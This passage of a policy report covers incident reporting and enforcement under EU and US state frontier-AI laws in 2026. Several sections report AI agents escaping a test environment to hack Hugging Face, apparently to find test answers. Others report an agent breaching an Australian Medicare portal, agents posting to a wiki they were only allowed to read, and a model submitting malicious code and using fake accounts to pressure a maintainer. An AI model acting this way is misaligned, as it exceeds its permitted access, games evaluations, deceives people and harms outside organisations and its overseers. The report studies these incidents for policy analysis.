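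| Claude Mythos 5 targets a software project during a UK test | July | Unclear | Detailed accounts in October | A UK government body ran the test |
| OpenAI agents take over a German-language wiki | Spring | Weeks before 5 September | By early September | The Commission confirmed a report on 7 September |
| OpenAI agents target RubyGems | May | Unclear | 11 September | No formal report to the AI Office by 18 September |

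### The Hugging Face breach

During an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, apparently to find answers to the test. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026, and OpenAI did not detect it for days, according to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026). Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself. It disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to Al Jazeera's *How are companies, governments responding to the OpenAI hack?* OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July, calling it "an unprecedented cyber incident", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports.

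OpenAI also reported the breach to the AI Office. If the Code's five-day deadline applied, the report was due by 26 July at the latest, because OpenAI must have known its models were involved by the time it announced this. It is unclear whether the report arrived by then.

Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post. OpenAI's report does not disprove this, because it could have arrived after the post. Even if the report arrived first, Hugging Face had already disclosed the breach publicly. In an interview with Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Benifei also discussed the gap left when the EU withdrew a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI.

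Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the breach. Fischer and Presta argue that the Act's definition may not cover it, because it caused no death, injury or other listed harm. They cite *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), in which Bastians and Herbosch instead conclude that the breach was reportable, but warn that future incidents may not be.

Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the Act's exemption for testing before release probably puts the breach outside the reporting rules. OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that it never released. But the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, points out that another model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. The Code's reporting commitment also covers a model's whole life cycle.

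Because a released model was involved, the case for a duty to report is stronger, at least for a company that has signed the Code. OpenAI chose to report, so the Commission got an account of the breach without having to show that such a duty existed. A developer that had not signed the Code and used only an unreleased model would have a much stronger case for not reporting.

California's law probably did not require a report, because nobody is known to have been hurt. The deception category is the closest fit, and its exclusion for tests that provoke deception might not apply, because this test was designed to measure hacking ability. The state would still have to show that a model had deceived OpenAI, rather than simply escaped, and that the deception demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. It is also unclear whether either model exceeded SB 53's compute threshold.

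Fischer and Presta conclude that none of the breakouts so far has clearly met California's definition, and note that no federal law clearly requires companies to report one. New York and Illinois will impose a shorter deadline of 72 hours in 2027, but they use essentially the same definition as California, so they will receive reports of the same few events sooner.

### The Australian Medicare portal

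In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a portal for statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the government, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI therefore probably discovered the breach in August, well after it happened. It later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation.

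No compute-triggered law required OpenAI to tell Australia. Reports under SB 53 go mainly to Cal OES, while reports under the EU's rules go to the AI Office and, where applicable, authorities in member states. Neither set of reporting rules requires a developer to warn the organisation its model has attacked, though that organisation may need the information most urgently.

OpenAI may still have had to report the breach to the AI Office. The Code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches has no explicit exception for victims outside the EU. OpenAI could argue that this breach was not serious because its effects were minor, but if it was serious, the deadline would have passed weeks before OpenAI contacted Australia. There is no public confirmation of an EU report. A breach that caused no death, injury or enormous financial loss would again fall short of California's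 definition.

Australia therefore learned of the breach from OpenAI, though no compute-triggered law required the company to report it. The delay shows the weakness of voluntary disclosure, which let OpenAI choose when and how to tell the government.

### The UK test of Claude Mythos 5

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were off. During the test, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. In its own account that October, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, Anthropic called the model's behaviour "a severe form of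 dishonesty".

California's SB 53 almost certainly did not require a report. Its deception category covers only deception of the developer, and the model tried to deceive the maintainer of an outside project. The other three categories require harm, and none occurred.

Under the EU Code, the episode looks more like a near miss, which the Code defines as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but did not. A company needs to report a near miss only if it may be connected to a serious incident the company is already reporting. There is no public evidence that Anthropic reported this test to the AI Office.

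The institute's own staff were running the test, so it did not need a report. The institute and Anthropic both chose to publish a detailed account about three months later.

### Incidents that outsiders uncovered

In the spring of 2026, thousands of OpenAI agents left about 18,000 messages on a little-used German-language wiki to communicate with one another. They had permission to read the wiki but not to post, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). Outside researchers discovered the activity, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. Its leadership had known for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

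Two days later, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but would not say when. Without that date, nobody outside the Commission and OpenAI can tell whether the report arrived before or after the researchers' findings became public, or whether it met the "without undue delay" standard. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. Regnier's confirmation is better evidence because he spoke on the record for the authority that received the report.

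It is also unclear why OpenAI treated the takeover as reportable. Nobody has demonstrated any theft or measurable harm, so neither the Act's definition nor the Code's deadlines clearly applied. OpenAI may have taken a broad view of its duty or filed because the story was about to come out.

OpenAI did not file a formal report on the third EU case. On 11 September, independent researchers revealed that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May. The researchers believed the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit a flaw. A week later, the Commission told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

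OpenAI probably had nothing to report if its account is right. If the agents attempted an attack, as the researchers say, it would matter whether the attempt led to a serious breach. Either way, the company first decides whether to report, and the AI Office may never learn of an incident that the company considers harmless.

According to Fischer and Presta, Google's Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it, and Google told the public only when a newspaper asked for comment almost two months later. It is unclear whether Google had informed any regulator by then.

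The Code requires signatories to look for serious incidents they might otherwise miss. They must check sources such as media reports, social media and research papers, and tell outsiders about any direct channels for reporting incidents. But the time limit for reporting to regulators starts only when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. In the Hugging Face case, the victim noticed the attack before the developer did.

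In mid-September, OpenAI announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster and disclosed further cases of models behaving unexpectedly. By 16 October, it had published 19 cases, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Only two OpenAI incidents are publicly known to have led to formal EU reports. Many of the 19 may not have qualified for formal reporting, but the public has learned far more about how often OpenAI's agents misbehave from the company's voluntary posts than from any regulator.

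### How many reports regulators received

The first figures from California may come in Cal OES's annual incident report, which is due on 1 January 2027, according to the state's official listing, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Officials can share individual reports with the Legislature and the governor, but companies may have removed what they consider trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025). The public cannot obtain the reports through a records request.

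A total of zero incident reports could mean that developers ignored the law, but it would also be consistent with full compliance, since none of the known incidents clearly had to be reported.

Article 55 does not require the AI Office to publish an equivalent yearly count. In October, the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about the Hugging Face breach and a separate incident in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. It had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

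According to a press report cited by Uuk, the Commission asked both companies more basic questions in November, including how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected, and how they had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

The Commission asked the companies how many incidents had occurred, which suggests that the reporting system had not given it a reliable total. The companies may have failed to report some serious incidents, or most incidents may have fallen outside the legal definition. The public record does not show which explanation is right, and the Commission has not published the companies' answers.

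## Checking and penalties: what regulators did with their powers

As of 6 December 2026, there was no public record of any regulator fining a developer under a compute-triggered law. The European Commission had sent formal questions to more than 30 companies and was reportedly preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic. California's Attorney General had sued OpenAI, but it was unclear whether the suit relied on SB 53.

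### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Commission has had four enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026, and it uses them through the AI Office.

| Power | What the Commission can do | Known use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers | More than 30 companies in August; OpenAI and Anthropic by October |
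| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test a model, or appoint experts to test it, and demand access | None announced |
| Measures (Article 93) | Make a provider comply or reduce a risk; restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None announced |
| Fine (Article 101) | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None announced |

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the first three powers are meant to escalate. The AI Office starts by asking for information. It can evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient, or if the Act's scientific panel issues a formal alert about a systemic risk. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can demand changes. Before doing so, it can hold a "structured dialogue" in which the provider offers commitments. The Commission can end the matter by making those commitments legally binding,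 much as it does in competition cases.

Recalling a model is the harshest measure, and it would work much better on a model that a company runs on its own servers than on one that people have already downloaded. The company can switch off European customers' access to a model on its servers. It can stop distributing a downloadable model but cannot retrieve the copies people already have.

The €15 million maximum applies to companies with turnover below €500 million, because 3% of their turnover would be less. Christoph puts the 3% maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. The Commission can also fine a company for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. A provider that obstructs an inquiry therefore risks a fine even if the Commission has no proof that its model is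 unsafe.

### From an evaluation to a fine

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the procedure for evaluations and fines. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

Before evaluating a model, the Commission issues a decision specifying the access it needs and the deadline. It can ask for the source code, the model's weights and the same level of access as the provider's employees. It can also make the provider turn off any logging of the Commission's activity, which would make it harder for the provider to learn what the tests were and prepare its next model for them.

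The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests. When judging their independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff or management, and any contracts with the provider over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to an expert, but the Commission decides.

If the Commission is considering a fine, it can open formal proceedings. It does not have to open them before requesting information or testing a model, so the lack of a formal case does not mean that nobody is investigating. The next steps are:

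1. The Commission sends the provider its preliminary findings.
2. The provider can then see the evidence. Only its outside lawyers and experts can normally see the full file without redactions.
3. The provider has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus supporting evidence.
4. The Commission fines the provider or closes the case. It can reopen a closed case if, for example, the provider breaks its commitments or gave misleading information.

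If the Commission sent its findings on 1 March 2027, the earliest deadline for a reply would be 22 March. The Commission has no deadline for reaching a decision, but it normally must impose any fine within five years of the conduct. Each investigative step, such as an information request, restarts the five years, up to ten years in total, excluding time spent in court. If a provider broke a rule on 1 September 2026 and the Commission first asked about it on 1 March 2030, the Commission could fine the provider until 1 March 2035.

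The regulation also lets the Commission order temporary measures before opening proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence suggests, at first sight, that the provider has broken the Act. These measures can include keeping a model off the market.

### The August requests

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. According to Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, each was titled "Simple request for information". Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia.

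Accounts differ on which questions went to every recipient. Borak cites a Commission spokesman as saying that the requests covered safety, security and how companies train their models. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) summarises a press interview with the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen. It describes two sets of requests, one to more than 30 companies about copyright, including the public summary of their training data, and one to selected developers of the most advanced models about security. Mätzler confirms that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Most likely, all the companies had to answer questions about copyright and transparency, and only the systemic-risk providers had to give detailed answers about safety.

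The safety questions covered three subjects:

- security, including whether models run in environments they cannot escape, and how the company prevents people or other AI systems from stealing them
- the access that outside evaluators receive, and what the company does about their recommendations
- how the company monitors use of its models after release

These questions go further than asking for a copy of a safety framework. A company could have an excellent document on outside evaluation but still ignore the evaluators' recommendations, and the second group of questions could reveal that.

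The Commission has not named the recipients. Virkkunen said it left out some developers because it was already in close dialogue with them. Cornelißen, citing a report by Agence Europe, writes that the requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. If so, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had recently broken into other organisations' systems, may not have received requests in the first round. The Commission would not say whether either company had received a request.

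### From a recall warning to planned investigations

On 11 September, a journalist asked the Commission about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. However, the Commission already had these powers, and it did not announce a measure against any model.

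By mid-October, the AI Office had sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this an investigation. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers questioned whether the Act applied, because it exempts research. The Act's scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control, according to the European Commission. There is no public record of the panel issuing a formal alert afterwards.

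Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that these could begin that month or slip to January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The October inquiries were therefore not formal proceedings, and the Commission had not announced any as of 6 December.

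According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research. Article 55 helps this argument because it requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its sale or use. The research exemption is still an obstacle, but a smaller one for OpenAI, because one of the models in the Hugging Face breach was already on sale in Europe.

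Timing may also be a problem, because the breach took place in July 2026 and the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August. It is unclear whether the Commission can fine a company for earlier conduct, and the implementing regulation does not settle this. If it cannot, a fine might have to be based on something that happened or continued after 2 August, such as inadequate safeguards or a misleading answer to the Commission.

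### Staff and outside evaluators

Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* gave a lower figure, 36, for the unit that evaluates advanced models. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported on 31 July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. It is unclear whether the 38 include people already counted in the safety unit.

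The office can also consult the 60 independent experts on the scientific panel, and it has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Employees can report violations to the office confidentially, and companies that build on another provider's model can complain to it about that provider. The Commission also sought bids for contracts to provide technical help with AI safety, including one on AI agents.

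The Next Web reports that before August, the AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled for months to gain access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both, according to Cornelißen. Anthropic had earlier offered ENISA access to Mythos voluntarily, so the tests are not evidence that the Commission used its new power to demand access.

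The independence rules could make experts harder to find. Christoph notes that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. Leading developers hire some of them, and a recent contract with a developer counts against an expert's independence from that company. The Commission may have to choose between someone who knows a company's models well and someone with fewer ties to it.

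Christoph also cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, about four times the size of the safety unit.

### Whether to start with dialogue

Five members of the European Parliament, including Axel Voss, a German conservative, and Brando Benifei, wrote to the Commission on 18 May 2026 about the AI Office's resources. They warned that its staffing plans did "not appear aligned with the scale and complexity of its foreseen tasks". The enforcement powers had not yet taken effect, so they were criticising the office's preparation, not its handling of cases. In July, think tanks, members of parliament and AI experts urged the office in an open letter to use its powers as soon as concerns arose.

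The Commission has talked to companies first. Virkkunen said it left some developers out of the August requests because it was already in dialogue with them, and Regnier has repeatedly pointed to its close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic. There is a reasonable case for this approach, since a company may fix a problem faster through an agreed commitment than through years of litigation, and a small office cannot run many formal cases at once.

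The October requests weaken that case. OpenAI and Anthropic were in close contact with the AI Office, yet the documents they volunteered after serious incidents did not satisfy it. Dialogue is more persuasive when a company expects a formal demand to follow, as one did here. The Commission has not announced any binding commitments, so there is no public evidence that the dialogue itself produced an enforceable change.

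The lack of fines after four months is not strong evidence of weak enforcement. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The Commission opened its first case under that law within months of the rules taking effect in August 2023, but the early cases produced no fines in their first year. If the Commission opens cases against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, its pace will be similar.

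### What California's Attorney General can do

Only the Attorney General, Rob Bonta, can sue for civil penalties under SB 53. Large frontier developers face up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity, for:

- failing to publish or submit a required document
- making a prohibited false statement
- failing to report a critical safety incident
- failing to follow their own safety framework

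The law does not specify how to count violations. Releasing one model without a promised safeguard might be a single violation, or a court might count each day without the safeguard as a separate one. The difference matters because a $1 million penalty is only 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. The EU's maximum fine for a company of that size is about 3%.

SB 53 also gives California no power to test a model or remove it from the market. The attorney general's office has to build a case from published documents, incident reports, whistleblowers and what it can obtain by subpoena.

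### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation of an SB 53 violation came less than six weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released it without safeguards that the framework required at that level, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). Those safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

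OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied with SB 53. It said the extra safeguards were needed only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the wording in the safety report released with the model.

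Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode disagreed that the wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project also doubted OpenAI's conclusion about autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on indirect ones.

OpenAI's explanation would be a better defence if it had published the clarification before deciding to release the model, because a company that can decide what an unclear promise means on launch day is barely bound by it. SB 53's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith might protect OpenAI from a claim that it misled the public, but the exemption does not cover a failure to follow the framework.

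The state would also have had to show that the Preparedness Framework was legally binding in February, because OpenAI had not yet published the framework it later wrote for SB 53. Another difficulty is that it is not publicly known whether OpenAI used more than 10^26 operations to train GPT-5.3-Codex.

The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. There is no public record of a finding, a penalty, or a decision to drop the matter.

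The two groups made a similar accusation after the Hugging Face breach, telling Fortune (2026) that the models involved appeared to have reached "critical", the highest cybersecurity level in the Preparedness Framework. Calvin pointed out that the framework requires certain safeguards at that level before development can continue. But by July OpenAI had its separate framework for SB 53, so even if the groups were right about the models, OpenAI could argue that it had broken only a voluntary promise.

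### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach in August. His office served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The office was also monitoring the rest of the industry's compliance with California law, and Bonta said it was looking "very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

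California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November. *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from his office, alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit also calls the company a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

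Public nuisance is a much older claim that does not depend on training compute, and a state can also challenge deceptive statements about safety under general consumer law. The suit could therefore succeed without proof that OpenAI broke SB 53. These older claims may fit the Hugging Face breach better, because the state would not have to prove that the models were trained with more than 10^26 operations or that the breach met SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident.

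## Vetoes, new state laws and attempts to override them

The 10^26 threshold stayed in use after the executive order that introduced it was revoked. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that used the threshold. A year later he signed another, which New York and Illinois then largely copied. Lawmakers kept the threshold but weakened the duties attached to it. Since 2025, the larger political fight has been over whether states may impose such duties at all.

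### SB 1047 and its veto

California's SB 1047 would have covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It would also have applied to some companies that spent at least $10 million modifying a covered model, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

Developers would have had to run safety tests and take steps to limit the risks they found, Fortune (2024) reported. They would also have needed a way to turn off any model they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). This requirement would not have covered copies that other people had already downloaded. If a model caused critical harm, its developer could have been sued. Before any such harm, the state could only have asked a court to order the developer to comply.

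The Legislature passed SB 1047 by a wide margin, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, asked whether a law should depend on a model's cost and computation or on the system's actual risks. He argued that a focus on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because small, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone used it for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

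The point about small models is sound, as DeepSeek-V3 showed three months later. But Newsom's alternative of regulating by use also has a gap, because a law limited to high-risk settings might not cover someone who gets help with a biological weapon from an ordinary chatbot.

Newsom asked a group of researchers led by Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had opposed the bill, to propose new guardrails. Their June 2025 report also criticised fixed thresholds. Three months later, Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 threshold. It dropped most of what had made SB 1047 demanding:

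- the duty to test models and limit the risks found, which became a duty to publish a safety framework and follow it
- the ability to shut a model down
- the provisions on liability for critical harm
- yearly outside audits
- the $10 million rule for modified models

Newsom's change of position suggests that he objected less to the threshold than to the duties. Michigan Public (2024) reported at the time of the veto that he also worried about burdening California's leading AI companies.

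### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it. In her signing memorandum, she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed in March 2026 replaced New York's trigger with California's.

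| | As signed, December 2025 | As amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which models count | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Over 10^26 operations |
| Who has the main duties | Developers that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |

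The $5 million rule, described in Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, would have partly closed a gap in the other laws. Suppose a large developer spends $6 million on compute to distil its biggest model into a smaller one. At the prices Clark assumed, that buys about 9 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the main threshold. The Act as signed would have covered the smaller model, but the amended version does not. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes the amended version as covering the same models as California's law. The amendments also removed a ban on releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

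New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and file disclosures with the state. They will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* listed the maximum penalty at signing as $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for any later one. The firm's alert on the amended law, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, lists a maximum of $1 million per violation.

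New York's law differs most from California's SB 53 in giving an office in the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write rules. SB 53 leaves the content of a safety framework mostly to the developer. New York's office might be able to require more, but it is too early to know whether it will. The New York law's duties start on 1 January 2027, so it has no compliance record yet.

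### Illinois and outside audits

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, passed the state House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to MeriTalk. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, although one law firm dates the signing to 7 July. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the act's definitions and thresholds closely follow those in California's and New York's laws.

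| | California | New York, as amended | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Revenue test for a large developer | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits a year later |

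Illinois is the first state to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). That requirement starts on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

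The auditor will check whether the company complied with the Act, which is narrower than checking whether its models are safe. If a company promises in its framework to run three tests before each release, an auditor can find out whether it ran them but may have no grounds to object that three were too few. Audits could still uncover problems that California would learn about only from a whistleblower, such as a safeguard that a company described but never installed.

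Like New York's law, the Illinois Act has no record yet. No fourth state appears to have enacted a compute trigger by early December 2026.

### South Korea and the EU's omnibus law

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its enforcement decree, rather than the Act itself, sets a threshold of 10^26 cumulative operations as one condition for the Act's safety duties. A developer that meets the conditions must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and have a way to monitor and respond to incidents. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so the law has little enforcement record.

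The EU amended its AI Act in 2026 through an "omnibus" law meant to simplify its digital rules. The law delayed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, but not the duties for general-purpose models. Europe's compute-triggered duties therefore started before its regulation by use, the approach Newsom had preferred to a compute threshold.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

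In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to use a large budget bill to bar states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI. The Senate voted 99–1 on 1 July to remove the ban. Supporters hoped to put a similar moratorium in that year's defence bill, but StateScoop reported in December that the final text did not include one.

President Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December 2025. In it, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some federal funding. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. The Federal Trade Commission had 90 days to explain when federal consumer law overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs, according to PRIA's *White House Pushes One AI Rule to End State Law Madness*.

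An executive order cannot override a state law. To do that, the administration needs an Act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. The consumer-law argument applies poorly to these three state laws, because they require developers to publish documents and report incidents, not to change a model's answers. A federal disclosure standard would threaten them more directly, if the commission had the authority to adopt one. The public record shows no federal lawsuit against SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois law, so no court has tested these arguments on a compute-triggered duty.

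The White House also pressured Republican allies in Florida and Utah not to pass AI laws, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026*. In its framework for federal legislation, the White House called for overriding any state law that regulates AI development, Government Technology reported. That would have included most of SB 53.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have moved the main requirements of the three state laws into federal law and let state attorneys general enforce them, according to a question-and-answer document from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). In return, states would have lost the power to regulate AI model development for three years.

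The trade satisfied few people. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called federal override of state laws a non-starter, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode state laws so broadly. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argued that overriding state laws would require bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of government involved.

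On 23 July, the two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would have blocked only new state laws on frontier developers' transparency, audits and incident reports, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post. The version revised in December no longer overrides stronger state laws. By early December 2026, every attempt in Congress since 2025 to override state laws had failed or stalled.

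### Whether the state laws form a patchwork

Supporters of a single federal law mainly argue that developers sell the same model nationwide and should not have to follow 50 sets of rules. In November 2025, President Trump demanded one standard "instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, made a similar case for the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

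State officials reply that Congress left them to act alone. Pritzker accused federal leaders of being "captive to special interests" that profit from a lack of regulation, the Daily Herald reported. In his 2024 veto message, Newsom also accepted that a California-only approach might be justified if Congress did nothing. State lawmakers also say they made their laws similar on purpose. They estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the US AI market, according to Dougherty. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concludes that the three states have created "essentially a national framework".

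So far, the states have the stronger case on compute-triggered laws. A developer can make one calculation to see whether it crosses all three thresholds, and it can usually satisfy the three laws by meeting the strictest version of each duty. If it identified a reportable incident on 1 March 2027, it would owe reports to New York and Illinois by 4 March and to California by 16 March, so it could meet every deadline by sending all three reports by 4 March.

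The three states' laws could still diverge. California must review its definition of a frontier model every year, New York's regulator can write its own rules, and Newsom's administration has recommended baseline safety standards that neither of the other states has. If California lowered its threshold to 10^25 and the others stayed at 10^26, a developer could have to publish a safety framework in California but have no obligations under the other two laws. Updating the threshold could therefore create the patchwork of state laws that critics fear.

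### The bills before Congress in December 2026

Congress was considering three major bills on frontier AI in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Main sponsors | Who checks models | Distinctive feature |
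|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Approval required before release |
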